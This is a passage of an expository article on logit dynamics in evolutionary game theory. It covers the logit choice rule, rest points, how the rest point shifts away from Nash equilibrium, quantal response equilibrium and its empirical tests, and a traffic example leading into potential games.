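# Logit dynamics in population games: convergence, stability and the shift away from Nash equilibrium

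## Population games, logit choice and the differential equation

The logit dynamic is a differential equation that describes how the mix of strategies in a large population changes when its members usually, but not always, switch to whichever strategy currently has the highest payoff. It belongs to evolutionary game theory, which studies how people adjust their behaviour instead of assuming that they already play an equilibrium. A standard example is commuters choosing between two roads. Each driver occasionally compares the travel times, with some error, and takes the road that seems quicker. The equation describes how the share of drivers on each road changes, and the noise level η sets how error-prone their comparisons are. The equation's rest points, called logit equilibria, are close to Nash equilibria when η is small and can be far from them when η is large.

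### The game

A population game is a game among many small players in which each strategy's payoff depends only on what share of players uses each strategy. Sandholm (2009), in *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics*, lists five features of situations that fit this model: the players are numerous, no single player noticeably affects the others, the players fall into a finite number of roles, they are anonymous to one another, and payoffs vary continuously with behaviour. Examples include road traffic, the routing of internet data and some conflicts between animals.

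In a single-population game, the agents form one population of total size 1, and each uses one of n strategies. The population state is the list x = (x_1, …, x_n) of the shares using each strategy, which are nonnegative and sum to 1. The set of all such lists is the simplex, which is a line segment when n = 2 and a triangle when n = 3. The game is a function F that assigns a payoff F_i(x) to each strategy i at each state x.

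The most common way to build such a function is random matching. In a symmetric two-player game with payoff matrix A, a player of strategy i earns A_ij against an opponent playing j. If opponents meet at random, a player faces strategy j with probability x_j, so the expected payoff to strategy i is F_i(x) = Σ_j A_ij x_j, or F(x) = Ax. With two populations, such as buyers and sellers, each has its own state and payoff matrix, and a buyer's payoff depends only on the mix of strategies among sellers. In traffic, by contrast, a driver's delay depends on how many others from the same town chose the same links, and it typically climbs steeply once a link fills up, so no matrix describes it. The definition of a population game covers these nonlinear cases too.

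A Nash equilibrium is a state at which no player can gain by switching, so every strategy in use has a payoff at least as high as that of every other strategy. Every population game has at least one Nash equilibrium; the general proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For example, suppose A has 1 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that F(x) = (x_1, 2x_2). The strategies could represent two technical standards, each useless unless others adopt it, with the second worth twice as much as the first at the same level of adoption. The payoffs are (1, 0) if everyone uses standard 1 and (0, 2) if everyone uses standard 2. Both states are strict Nash equilibria because switching gives a strictly lower payoff. The payoffs are equal when x_1 = 2x_2, which gives a third equilibrium at x = (2/3, 1/3), where both standards have a payoff of 2/3.

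The traditional reason for expecting a population to be at one of these states assumes that players understand the game and correctly anticipate what everyone else will do. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005), in *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, object that this assumption grows stronger as the number of players grows, so it is least convincing in the games considered here. The alternative is to specify a simple rule by which individuals revise their choices and then work out where the population goes.

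### Logit choice, derived twice

Under the logit rule, a player who reconsiders at state x picks strategy i with probability

L_i(x) = exp(F_i(x)/η) / Σ_j exp(F_j(x)/η).

The vector L(x) of these probabilities is the logit response. The odds of i against j are exp((F_i − F_j)/η), so only payoff differences matter. In the example with two standards, the payoffs are 0.5 and 1 when half the population uses each. A reviser then picks the better standard 62 percent of the time at η = 1, about 88 percent at η = 0.25, and more than 99 percent at η = 0.1. As η goes to infinity, all strategies become equally likely. As η goes to zero, the logit response approaches the best response, with an even split if several strategies tie for best.

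One derivation of this formula comes from discrete choice theory, which economists use to model how people pick from a short list of options. Suppose that a reviser acts not on F_i but on F_i + ε_i, where ε_i is a random shock to the payoff of strategy i. The shocks may stand for errors in perceiving payoffs, for slips in carrying out a decision, or for real but passing differences in taste. Let them be independent across strategies, each with the Gumbel (or extreme-value) distribution

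P(ε_i ≤ c) = exp(−exp(−c/η − γ)),

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant and serves only to give the shocks an average of zero. Their standard deviation is about 1.28η, so the noise level is directly proportional to the spread of the shocks.

If the shock to strategy i is c, a rival strategy j ends up below F_i + c with probability exp(−u·m_j/m_i), where u = exp(−c/η − γ) and m_j = exp(F_j/η). Since the shocks are independent, the probability that all rivals end up below is the product of these terms, exp(−u·Σ_{j≠i} m_j/m_i). Averaging over c means integrating this product over u from 0 to infinity with weight exp(−u). The weight supplies the j = i term, so the integrand becomes exp(−u·Σ_j m_j/m_i), with j now running over all strategies, and the integral equals m_i/Σ_j m_j, which is the logit formula.

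The other derivation has no random shocks at all. Let the player choose a whole list of probabilities y = (y_1, …, y_n) so as to maximise

Σ_i y_i F_i(x) − η Σ_i y_i log y_i.

The quantity −Σ y_i log y_i is the Shannon entropy of y, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. It is zero when one strategy has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, log n, when all strategies are equally likely. The player therefore trades expected payoff against spread, at a rate of exchange η. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, at the maximum the derivative F_i − η log y_i − η has to be the same number for every i. Solving for y_i makes it proportional to exp(F_i/η), which is the logit formula again. The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum. The slope of the entropy term is infinite where a probability hits zero, so no strategy ever drops out entirely. Eric van Damme,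 a game theorist, suggested reading terms of this kind as control costs: it takes effort to make mistakes very rare. (At a rest point, where y = x, the same condition makes F_i − η log x_i, the virtual payoff, equal across strategies.)

The maximum value of the entropy problem is η log Σ_j exp(F_j/η), which is also the expected value of the largest shocked payoff in the Gumbel model. The derivative of this function with respect to F_i is L_i.

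Gumbel shocks and entropy give the same choice rule, and the representation theorem in Hofbauer and Sandholm (2001), *Evolution and Learning in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, extends this equivalence to any shocks whose joint density is positive everywhere and smooth enough for choice probabilities to vary smoothly with payoffs. For any such shocks, there is a function v(y), strictly convex and infinitely steep at the edge of the simplex, such that the choice probabilities maximise Σ y_i F_i − v(y). The proof starts from the fact that raising the payoff of j lowers the probability of i by exactly as much as raising the payoff of i lowers the probability of j. This symmetry makes the choice probabilities the gradient of a single function, which is convex. Its Legendre transform, which turns one convex function into another by exchanging slopes and positions, is v.

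Not every cost-based rule can be derived from random shocks. With four or more strategies, for example, the cost v(y) = −Σ log y_i is well behaved, but no distribution of shocks produces the choices it implies. Shock-based rules must satisfy sign conditions on their higher derivatives that cost-based rules can violate. Under general shocks the choice probabilities are awkward multiple integrals, whereas the cost form is an ordinary maximisation problem, and several of the main convergence proofs use only the cost form. Hofbauer and Sandholm note an exception in supermodular games, where a shift by others toward higher-numbered strategies makes those strategies relatively more attractive. Their convergence proof for these games needs the extra structure of shock-based rules, and the result does not extend to every cost function.

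If a rule in this family gives each strategy a weight that depends only on that strategy's payoff, and chooses strategies with probability proportional to their weights, it is a logit rule for some η.

### From individual revisions to a differential equation

Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, names two assumptions behind equations of this type, inertia and myopia. Inertia means that players reconsider their strategies only occasionally, and myopia means that when they do, they respond to current payoffs without forecasting future ones. The assumptions support each other, since a strategy with a high payoff now will probably keep it for a while if most players are slow to switch.

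Now take N players, N being large, and give each an alarm clock that rings at random moments, on average once per unit of time and independently of the other clocks. A player whose clock rings draws a new strategy from L(x), which may be the old one again. During a short interval dt about N·dt clocks ring. Of these, about N·x_i·dt belong to players of strategy i, who all leave it for the moment. About N·L_i(x)·dt of the revisers choose i. The number of players using i therefore changes by N(L_i(x) − x_i)dt, and dividing by N and by dt gives the logit dynamic:

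dx_i/dt = L_i(x) − x_i, or dx/dt = L(x) − x.

The inflow to strategy i is L_i(x) and the outflow is x_i. At each moment, the state moves directly toward the point L(x) at a speed equal to its distance from that point, and L(x) shifts as the state moves. In the example with two standards, at an even split and η = 0.25, 88 percent of revisers choose standard 2 and 50 percent were already using it, so its share grows at a rate of 0.38. If agents revised twice as often, the state would follow the same path at twice the speed. With several populations, each follows its own equation of the same form, and the equations are linked because payoffs in one population can depend on the states of the others.

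The derivation replaces random numbers of revisions with their averages, which a law of large numbers justifies over any fixed period when N is large. It also assumes that a player who revises knows, at least roughly, the current payoff of every strategy. Some imitation rules need less information because a player compares only two payoffs, while rules that require the average payoff in the population need more.

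A differential equation can have several solutions from the same starting state. For example, dz/dt = (3/2)z^(1/3), started at z = 0, has one solution that stays at zero and others that stay there for any length of time and then move away. This happens because the slope of the right-hand side is unbounded near zero. A Lipschitz condition rules this out by requiring the difference in velocity between two states to be at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. If the payoffs F satisfy this condition, so does L(x) − x for any η > 0, and the Picard–Lindelöf theorem then gives exactly one path from each starting state. The path also stays in the simplex. The components of L(x) − x sum to zero, so the shares still sum to 1, and when x_i = 0 the rate of change is L_i(x), which is positive, so the state moves inward from the edge. An unused strategy therefore gains players immediately,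 whereas under pure imitation it would stay unused.

### What happens without noise

Setting the noise to zero gives the best response dynamic, which Itzhak Gilboa and Akihiko Matsui introduced in 1991. Revisers always switch to an optimal strategy, so the state moves toward a best response. The direction of motion jumps where the best response changes, and at a tie more than one direction is possible. The dynamic is therefore a differential inclusion, an equation whose right-hand side is a set.

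Let d be the share using standard 2 in the earlier example. Below d = 1/3, standard 1 is better and dd/dt = −d. Above it, standard 2 is better and dd/dt = 1 − d. At exactly 1/3 both are best responses, and according to Sandholm the population may stay there, leave immediately for either end, or wait for any length of time and then leave. Some games have best response paths that leave and return to a mixed equilibrium endlessly. Paths can also reach an equilibrium in finite time, which solutions of a Lipschitz equation cannot do unless they start there. For example, if the payoff to each of two strategies is minus the share of the population using it, a population that starts with everyone on one strategy reaches the even split after log 2 ≈ 0.69 units of time and stays there.

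With noise, the equation for the two standards becomes

dd/dt = 1/(1 + exp(−(3d − 1)/η)) − d.

For small η, the logit dynamic is nearly the best response dynamic except in a thin band around d = 1/3, where a steep but smooth curve replaces the jump. Only one path leaves each starting point. The smooth version is also preferable for modelling because, under exact best response, a tiny error about whether d is above or below 1/3 reverses every reviser's choice.

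John Harsanyi added small random shocks to payoffs in 1973 to explain why players would randomise. Lawrence Blume, in papers of 1993 and 1997, and Peyton Young, in 1998, first built models of evolving populations on such shocks, using the logit rule and random matching. Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps introduced smoothed best responses into the theory of learning in 1993, and the logit dynamic first appears as a differential equation in Fudenberg and David Levine's work of 1998. Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm then developed the general theory in two articles. The first, published in 2002, treats learning in ordinary games with a few players, and the second, published in 2007, extends the convergence results to population games with nonlinear payoffs. Experimental economists reached the same equilibria while trying to fit laboratory data. The quantal response equilibrium, which Richard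 McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed for this purpose in 1995, is a logit equilibrium in its most common form.

### Rest points and stability

A rest point is a state at which dx/dt = 0, so for the logit dynamic it is a state with x = L(x). Individuals keep switching strategies there, but inflow and outflow balance. A rest point is asymptotically stable if paths that start near enough to it remain near it and converge to it. The definition needs both conditions because paths can converge to a rest point without remaining near it. For example, if a point moves clockwise round a circle that has a single rest point, every path converges to the rest point, but a path that starts just past it travels all the way round first. A rest point is globally asymptotically stable if it is asymptotically stable and every path converges to it.

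Explicit formulas for the paths are rarely available, so proofs of convergence usually use a Lyapunov function, a function of the state that moves in one direction along every path that is not at rest. If a smooth function is zero at one state, and at every other state is positive and strictly decreasing along the path through it, then the state where it is zero is globally asymptotically stable. In the simplest case, payoffs do not depend on x. The target L(x) is then a constant c, the gap x − c shrinks in proportion to exp(−t), and the squared distance to c is a Lyapunov function. In most games the target changes with x and the distance to a rest point may grow for a time, so the proof needs a different function, which varies from one class of games to another.

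Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, collect basic results on the rest points. At every noise level η > 0 there is at least one logit equilibrium, and any limit of logit equilibria as η goes to zero is a Nash equilibrium. At a fixed positive η, logit and Nash equilibria generally differ. At the mixed Nash equilibrium, for example, a third of the population uses standard 2 and both standards give the same payoff. Revisers therefore split evenly between them, so the share d using standard 2 rises at a rate of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 and the equilibrium is not a rest point. With η = 0.1, the nearby rest point is at d ≈ 0.306.

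## A game with a dominant strategy: how the entropy term moves the rest point

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. A player always earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that a cooperator earns 2 against another cooperator and 0 against a defector, and that a defector earns 3 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector. When members of a large population meet at random and a share x_C of them cooperates, the payoffs are F_C = 2x_C for cooperators and F_D = 2x_C + 1 for defectors. Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators at every state, so defecting is a dominant strategy and the only Nash equilibrium has no cooperators.

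A logit reviser responds only to the payoff difference and therefore cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/η)), whatever the others do. The share of cooperators at the logit equilibrium equals this probability, which is 0.018 at η = 0.25, 0.119 at η = 0.5 and 0.269 at η = 1. The target L(x) is constant, so every path converges to it exponentially, as in a game with constant payoffs. At η = 0.5, a population that starts with everyone cooperating has 44 percent cooperators after one unit of time and 16 percent after three.

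In most Prisoner's Dilemmas the advantage of defecting varies with the number of cooperators, and the rest point has no elementary formula. Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024), in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*, express it through a function that solves y·exp(y) + r·y = z for y, and they prove that a Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one rest point at every noise level. A shorter argument gives the same result. With x for the share of cooperators, a rest point satisfies

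log(x/(1 − x)) = (F_C − F_D)/η.

The right side is a straight line that stays below zero, so any solution has x below 1/2. As x rises from 0 to 1/2, the left side increases from minus infinity to zero along a concave curve. Because this curve is concave, starts below the line and ends above it, it crosses the line only once.

### Equal virtual payoffs

Write Z for the sum Σ_j exp(F_j/η). At a rest point x_i = exp(F_i/η)/Z, and taking logarithms and multiplying by η gives

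F_i(x) − η log x_i = η log Z.

The right side does not depend on i, so the virtual payoff on the left is the same for every strategy. The converse also holds. If all virtual payoffs equal some number c, then x_i = exp((F_i − c)/η). The shares sum to 1, so exp(c/η) equals Z, and x is the logit response to itself.

*Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) describes the logit equilibria of F as the Nash equilibria of a second, "virtual" game with payoffs F_i − η log x_i. (There are further terms if players judge payoffs from a small sample of opponents.) An ordinary Nash equilibrium may leave bad strategies unused, but every equilibrium of the virtual game uses all strategies, because a strategy's virtual payoff grows without limit as its share goes to zero. A state is therefore a rest point exactly when virtual payoffs are equal across the strategies of each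 population. Sandholm proves this equivalence for the whole family of cost-based choice rules, with the slope of the cost function in place of the logarithm.

The Prisoner's Dilemma at η = 0.5 illustrates the theorem. The table compares the rest point with a state with 1 percent cooperators.

| State | Strategy | True payoff | Entropy term | Virtual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_C = 0.119 | Cooperate | 0.24 | 1.06 | 1.30 |
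| x_C = 0.119 | Defect | 1.24 | 0.06 | 1.30 |
| x_C = 0.01 | Cooperate | 0.02 | 2.30 | 2.32 |
| x_C = 0.01 | Defect | 1.02 | 0.01 | 1.03 |

At the rest point, the entropy term gives cooperation an advantage of exactly 1, which cancels its disadvantage in true payoffs. At the second state, cooperation is rarer and the entropy term more than offsets that disadvantage. Only 1 percent of revising players there were cooperating before, but about 12 percent choose to cooperate, so cooperation becomes more common despite its lower payoff. The entropy term expresses this effect in units of payoff. It has little influence far from the edges of the simplex, and at an even split it adds the same 0.35 to both strategies.

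No player uses virtual payoffs to choose. At the second state, someone who maximised them would cooperate with certainty, while a logit reviser cooperates with probability 0.119. The entropy term in the reviser's maximisation problem contains the choice probabilities y_i, which equal the population shares x_i only at a rest point. In some work in spatial economics that Osawa cites, however, −η log x_i is part of households' true payoffs because it represents the congestion they suffer in location i.

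### The direction of motion

Under many evolutionary dynamics, strategies that gain users have higher payoffs on balance than strategies that lose them, a property called positive correlation. Formally, Σ V_i F_i is positive whenever V is not zero, where V is the velocity of the state and F_i is the payoff to strategy i. The logit dynamic violates this property. When everyone defects and η = 0.5, the share of cooperators grows at a rate of 0.119 and the share of defectors shrinks at the same rate, although the payoff to defecting is higher by 1. The sum is therefore −0.119, and it is negative at every state with fewer cooperators than the rest point.

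The property returns once virtual payoffs replace true ones. To prove it, take a state x at which every strategy is in use and write y = L(x), so that V = y − x. The logit formula gives F_i = η log y_i + η log Z, and the virtual payoff of strategy i is therefore η(log y_i − log x_i) + η log Z. The components of V sum to zero, so the common term η log Z drops out of the inner product:

Σ V_i (F_i − η log x_i) = η Σ (y_i − x_i)(log y_i − log x_i).

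The logarithm is increasing, so the two brackets in each term have the same sign. The sum is positive unless y = x, which happens only at a rest point. For example, with 1 percent cooperators, cooperation grows at a rate of 0.109 and has a virtual advantage of 1.30, so the inner product is about 0.14. Sandholm's general proof of this *virtual positive correlation* follows the same steps but uses the strict convexity of the cost function instead of the increasing logarithm. The inequality helps prove convergence in potential games, where the virtual payoffs are the slopes of a modified potential that must then rise along every path.

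### The loss in payoffs

Equal virtual payoffs also limit how much players lose by choosing noisily. Average the virtual payoffs at a logit equilibrium, weighting each strategy by its share. The result is the average true payoff plus η times the entropy of x. Since all virtual payoffs are equal, the best strategy k has this same virtual payoff, F_k − η log x_k, and this is at least F_k because log x_k is not positive. Therefore

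max_i F_i − Σ x_i F_i ≤ η · (−Σ x_i log x_i) ≤ η log n.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma at η = 0.5, the average payoff is 0.119 below the best payoff, because 11.9 percent of players each forgo a payoff of 1. The entropy bound on this gap is 0.18, and the cruder bound, η log 2, is 0.35.

The bound compares two payoffs at the same state, so noise can still leave a population better off than it would be at the Nash equilibrium. The average payoff in this game is 1 + x_C, which is 1.119 at the logit equilibrium and 1 when everyone defects. It rises with cooperation because a player who cooperates gives up 1 but raises the combined payoff of the others by 2. The forgone payoff may also reflect a player's tastes rather than an error. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that large payoff shocks are a natural assumption when people's taste for variety is at least as strong as the preferences that the game's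 payoffs describe. A player with such a taste may be better off cooperating.

The state can move far from the Nash equilibrium even when the loss in payoff is small. If defecting paid only 0.01 more than cooperating, 49.5 percent of the population would still cooperate at η = 0.5, with an average payoff loss of 0.005. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) mentions a more striking case, the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claim a sum of money and the lower claimant receives a bonus. For some values of the bonus, the Nash equilibrium is at the lowest possible claim, while nearly all choices in the logit equilibrium are close to the highest.

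### How far the state moves

At low noise, the size of the distortion depends on the kind of Nash equilibrium that the logit equilibrium approaches. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the distortion vanishes very quickly as η falls. Halving η three times, from 1 to 0.125, reduces the share of cooperators from 0.269 to 0.119, then to 0.018 and then to 0.0003.

Other strict Nash equilibria behave in the same way. Suppose everyone uses strategy k and every other strategy pays at least δ less. Choose δ′ slightly below δ. Payoffs are continuous, so the gap stays above δ′ at all states where the other strategies have shares of at most some small ε. At any such state, L_j is at most exp(−δ′/η) for every j other than k, because the denominator of the logit formula includes exp(F_k/η). When η is small enough, this bound is less than ε, so L maps the set of such states into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point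 theorem, this set contains a rest point. Each strategy other than k has a share of at most exp(−δ′/η) there, so the displacement is exponentially small.

All strategies have the same payoff at an interior Nash equilibrium. At a rest point of the logit dynamic, the virtual payoffs are equal instead, so payoff differences must offset the entropy term: F_i − F_j = η log(x_i/x_j). The logarithms change little near the Nash equilibrium, so the required differences are of order η. If every small move of the state changes some payoff difference at a nonzero rate, a move of order η is enough to produce these differences.

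With two strategies the shift has a simple formula. Let x be the share using strategy 1 and suppose that F_1 − F_2 = λ(x − x*), where x* is the interior Nash equilibrium and λ is the rate at which the advantage of strategy 1 grows with its share. A rest point satisfies log(x/(1 − x)) = λ(x − x*)/η, or

x − x* = (η/λ) log(x/(1 − x)) ≈ (η/λ) log(x*/(1 − x*)).

The last step replaces x by x* inside the logarithm, which is accurate when η is small. In the earlier example of two technical standards, the second has λ = 3 and x* = 1/3. At η = 0.1 the formula gives a shift of −0.023 and a rest point at 0.310, while the true value is 0.306. Dividing the shift by 1 − η/(λx*(1 − x*)), which accounts for the change in the logarithm, moves the estimated rest point to 0.306.

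The rest point does not shift if x* = 1/2. Otherwise, the direction of the shift depends on the sign of λ. Revisers split evenly at x*, so if x* is below one half, strategy 1 gains users there. The flows balance only where strategy 1's payoff is somewhat lower than strategy 2's. When λ is positive, as with the standards, this happens at a share below x*, so the noise moves the rest point away from one half. When λ is negative, as with drivers on a crowded road, it happens at a share above x*, so the rest point moves toward one half.

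### Payoff scale and duplicated strategies

Payoffs enter the logit formula only through the ratio F_i/η, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving the noise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with η = 1, doubling the payoffs cuts the share of cooperators from 0.269 to 0.119. The noise level η is therefore measured in units of payoff, and a value of 0.5 can't be interpreted without knowing whether the payoffs are in cents or dollars.

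If η stays fixed, the formula also predicts that people choose more accurately when more is at stake. In experiments in 2002, Laury and Holt raised payoffs from several dollars to several hundred, but the variation in choices did not diminish. Discussing this result, Goeree and colleagues suggest that errors grow with the sums involved. An error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. For such cases they propose a power rule, which makes choice probabilities proportional to F_i^(1/μ), where μ is a noise parameter. These probabilities stay the same when all payoffs are multiplied by a constant but change when a constant is added. The reverse is true of logit.

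The distortion also depends on how the modeller lists the strategies. If defection is listed twice, under two names with the same payoffs, then at η = 0.5 each copy has weight exp(2) ≈ 7.39, cooperation has weight 1, and the share of cooperators falls from 0.119 to 1/(1 + 2 · 7.39) ≈ 0.063. The second copy has the same effect as raising the payoff advantage of defection from 1 to 1 + η log 2, or about 1.35. Duplicating cooperation instead would raise the share of cooperators to 0.21. No one cooperates in the Nash equilibrium, whichever strategy is duplicated.

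This happens because the odds between two strategies depend only on their own payoffs, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the random-shock model, each copy of defection receives its own independent shock, so defection has two chances of a favourable draw. If the copies shared one shock, the share of cooperators would remain 0.119. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) observe in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that one might expect similar strategies to have similar shocks, and economists have put considerable effort into choice models that allow for this. The strategies in a logit model should therefore be options that people evaluate separately.

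### Limits as the noise vanishes

If a sequence of logit equilibria converges as the noise level η falls to zero, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. This follows from the payoff bound, since the average payoff at each logit equilibrium is within η log n of the best payoff. Payoffs are continuous, so at the limit the average equals the best, which is possible only if every strategy in use is optimal.

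Some Nash equilibria are not the limit of any sequence of logit equilibria. Suppose that strategy 1 has payoff x_1, the share of the population using it, and strategy 2 always has payoff zero. If everyone uses strategy 2, both payoffs are zero and no one gains by switching, so this state is a Nash equilibrium. But strategy 1's payoff is never lower than strategy 2's, so at every noise level at least half of all revisers choose strategy 1, and every logit equilibrium has x_1 of at least 1/2. As the noise goes to zero, the rest points converge to the other Nash equilibrium, x_1 = 1. Gavin and colleagues prove that in almost all two-strategy games the rest points converge to the full set of Nash equilibria, but they count a state where everyone uses the same strategy as an equilibrium only if the other strategy has a strictly lower payoff.

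If defection is listed as two identical strategies, any division of the population between them is a Nash equilibrium. The two copies have equal shares in every logit equilibrium, so only the even division is a limit of logit equilibria as the noise goes to zero.

When noise is very high, a game has only one logit equilibrium, which is close to uniform choice. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) proved in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* that, in generic games (all but exceptional ones), following the curve of logit equilibria from that point as the noise falls to zero selects a unique Nash equilibrium.

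### Logit equilibrium as a model of real play

In McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium, players choose based on relative expected payoffs, with random errors, and correctly expect others to do the same. The errors need not follow the Gumbel distribution that produces logit choice. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated the noise by maximum likelihood from a variety of experimental data.

*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) compares logit equilibria with laboratory results from games in which subjects met new partners at random. The table shows three of these games, two Prisoner's Dilemmas and one battle of the sexes, all at η = 2.5 in the units of the experiments. In this battle of the sexes, players earn nothing if they choose the same action; otherwise, one action pays 2 and the other pays 6. The percentages are rates of cooperation in the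 first two games and of choosing the action that pays 2 in the third.

| Experiment | Nash equilibrium | Logit equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Andreoni and Miller (1993) | 0% | 15–16% | 10–20% in most rounds |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Cooper and others (1996) | 0% | 22% | 20–25% in later rounds |
| Battle of the sexes, Cooper and others (1989) | 25% | 39% | 37% |

The logit predictions, which use one noise level for all three games, are much closer to the data than the Nash predictions. But Goeree and colleagues warn that there is no general reason to expect a noise level from one experiment to work in another with different subjects and payments.

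A single Prisoner's Dilemma is a weak test of the logit model because η can be chosen to fit the observed cooperation rate. In the game with a constant payoff gap of 1, any cooperation rate x below one half is exactly the logit equilibrium when η = 1/log((1 − x)/x). A rate of 20 percent gives η ≈ 0.72, and 45 percent gives η ≈ 5. Goeree and colleagues concede that the model has little empirical content in this game unless the experiment includes other treatments.

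Haile and colleagues proved a much stronger result about quantal response equilibrium in general. In any finite game, any pattern of play that gives every strategy a positive probability is an equilibrium for some set of errors with mean zero. This remains true if the errors must be independent across strategies but may have different distributions, and also if they must have the same distribution but may be correlated. An example from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey applies directly to the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Suppose defection has no error and the error for cooperation is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. Cooperation then seems better 90 percent of the time, so 90 percent of players cooperate in equilibrium, although defecting is dominant.

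Defenders of the theory reply that researchers do not use such errors. Applications normally assume independent errors with identical distributions, under which a dominated strategy in a two-strategy game can never attract half of the choices. In their 2005 paper, which answers an earlier draft by Haile and colleagues, Goeree and colleagues replace assumptions about errors with four conditions on choice probabilities:

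- every strategy has a positive probability;
- probabilities change smoothly with payoffs;
- raising a strategy's payoff, with the others fixed, raises its probability;
- strategies with higher payoffs have higher probabilities.

An equilibrium that meets these conditions is called *regular*. An unequal version of matching pennies shows how much the conditions rule out. Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Row earns 9 at Up and Left, 1 at Down and Right, and −1 otherwise, while Column loses 1 in the first two cases and wins 1 otherwise. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left one time in six. In a regular equilibrium, Row plays Up at least half the time and Column plays Left between one sixth and one half of the time. These ranges contain only 16.7 percent of all pairs of probabilities. The conditions also imply that Row plays Up more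 often if the payoff of 9 increases, and laboratory subjects do respond to their own payoffs in this way. The Nash equilibrium implies no change, because Row's probabilities must keep Column indifferent and Column's payoffs are the same.

Haile and colleagues accept that such conditions make the theory testable, but note that the prediction about changing payoffs requires the errors to have the same distribution across games. Researchers have often estimated a new η for each treatment instead. One study of the traveller's dilemma explained behaviour across treatments with a single distribution, but a formal test on auction data rejected a fixed distribution. Having three strategies makes the theory easier to test, because the data then contain two independent proportions, while varying η traces only a curve. But in one three-strategy game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, logit choice nearly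 eliminates one strategy and allows almost any division between the other two, as long as the Nash strategy is at least as common as the other remaining strategy.

Haile and colleagues therefore recommend comparing behaviour across related games. For example, if two games differ only in payoffs, one can rank a player's strategies by how much their expected payoffs rise from one game to the other, relative to the player's average. If the error distribution is fixed, the combined probability of the top k strategies must not fall, for any k. Another approach is to accept less precise predictions. To address the objection that functional forms are arbitrary, Goeree, Holt and colleagues propose a solution in *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium* that predicts a set of outcomes without specifying a response function.

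Later experiments have tested the theory without assuming logit choice. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, use the fact that choice probabilities under random shocks are the gradient of a convex function. When payoffs change between two games, the probabilities must therefore shift, on balance, toward the strategies whose payoffs rose, and similar inequalities apply to longer sequences of games. In data from several versions of matching pennies, they reject the theory for all subjects pooled, but for more than half of the subjects individually they cannot reject it. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, find that rejections become much more frequent when they assume risk neutrality, logistic errors and identical subjects. The evidence is thus less favourable to a single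 logit formula for everyone than to the broader idea that people make mistakes less often when they lose more by them.

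## Drivers choosing routes: convergence through a perturbed potential

A large population of drivers commutes between two towns by one of two roads. The narrow road takes x units of time when a share x of the drivers uses it, and the wide road always takes 1. Payoffs are negative travel times, −x and −1. The narrow road is quicker as long as anyone uses the wide one, so at the only Nash equilibrium everyone uses the narrow road and every trip takes 1.

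The average travel time is x · x + (1 − x) · 1, or 1 − x(1 − x). It is lowest at an even split, where it equals 3/4. At the Nash equilibrium it equals 1, which is 4/3 of the minimum. Sandholm proves that this ratio never exceeds 4/3 in a road network where the delay on each link is a nonnegative constant plus a nonnegative multiple of its traffic.

At a logit equilibrium, the share on the narrow road satisfies log(x/(1 − x)) = (1 − x)/η. The table gives the solutions for several noise levels.

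| Noise level η | Share on the narrow road | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Nash) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.966 | 0.968 |
| 0.1 | 0.837 | 0.863 |
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.760 |
| infinite | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The distortion shortens the average trip at every noise level. At η = 0.1, drivers on the wide road still need 1 unit of time, as they would at the Nash equilibrium, but the 84 percent on the narrow road need only 0.837. A driver who leaves the narrow road shortens the trip for everyone who stays, but drivers who minimise only their own travel time ignore this benefit.

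The shift of 0.163 is large for such a low noise level, even though everyone uses the same road at the Nash equilibrium, because that equilibrium is not strict. When everyone is on the narrow road, the two roads take equally long, so revising drivers split evenly and the share on the narrow road begins to fall at a rate of 1/2. If the wide road took 2 instead of 1, the Nash equilibrium would be strict, and fewer than 5 drivers in 100,000 would use the wide road at η = 0.1.

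When a share y of drivers takes the wide road, the narrow road is quicker by exactly y, so it has no advantage until some drivers use the wide one. The rest point satisfies y = η log((1 − y)/y), and the logarithm grows as y gets smaller. For small η the shift is therefore of order η log(1/η), larger than the order-η shift near a typical interior equilibrium. When η falls tenfold from 0.1 to 0.01, y falls only about fivefold, from 0.163 to 0.034.

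### Potential games and congestion games

In a potential game, the payoffs are the slopes of a single function f, the potential, so that ∂f/∂x_i = F_i for every strategy i. The slopes may also differ from the payoffs by a term that is the same for all strategies of a population, because only payoff differences affect choices. If a small group of players switches from strategy i to strategy j, the potential changes by the size of the group times F_j − F_i, so it rises when j has the higher payoff. Every local maximum of the potential is a Nash equilibrium, although some Nash equilibria are not local maxima.

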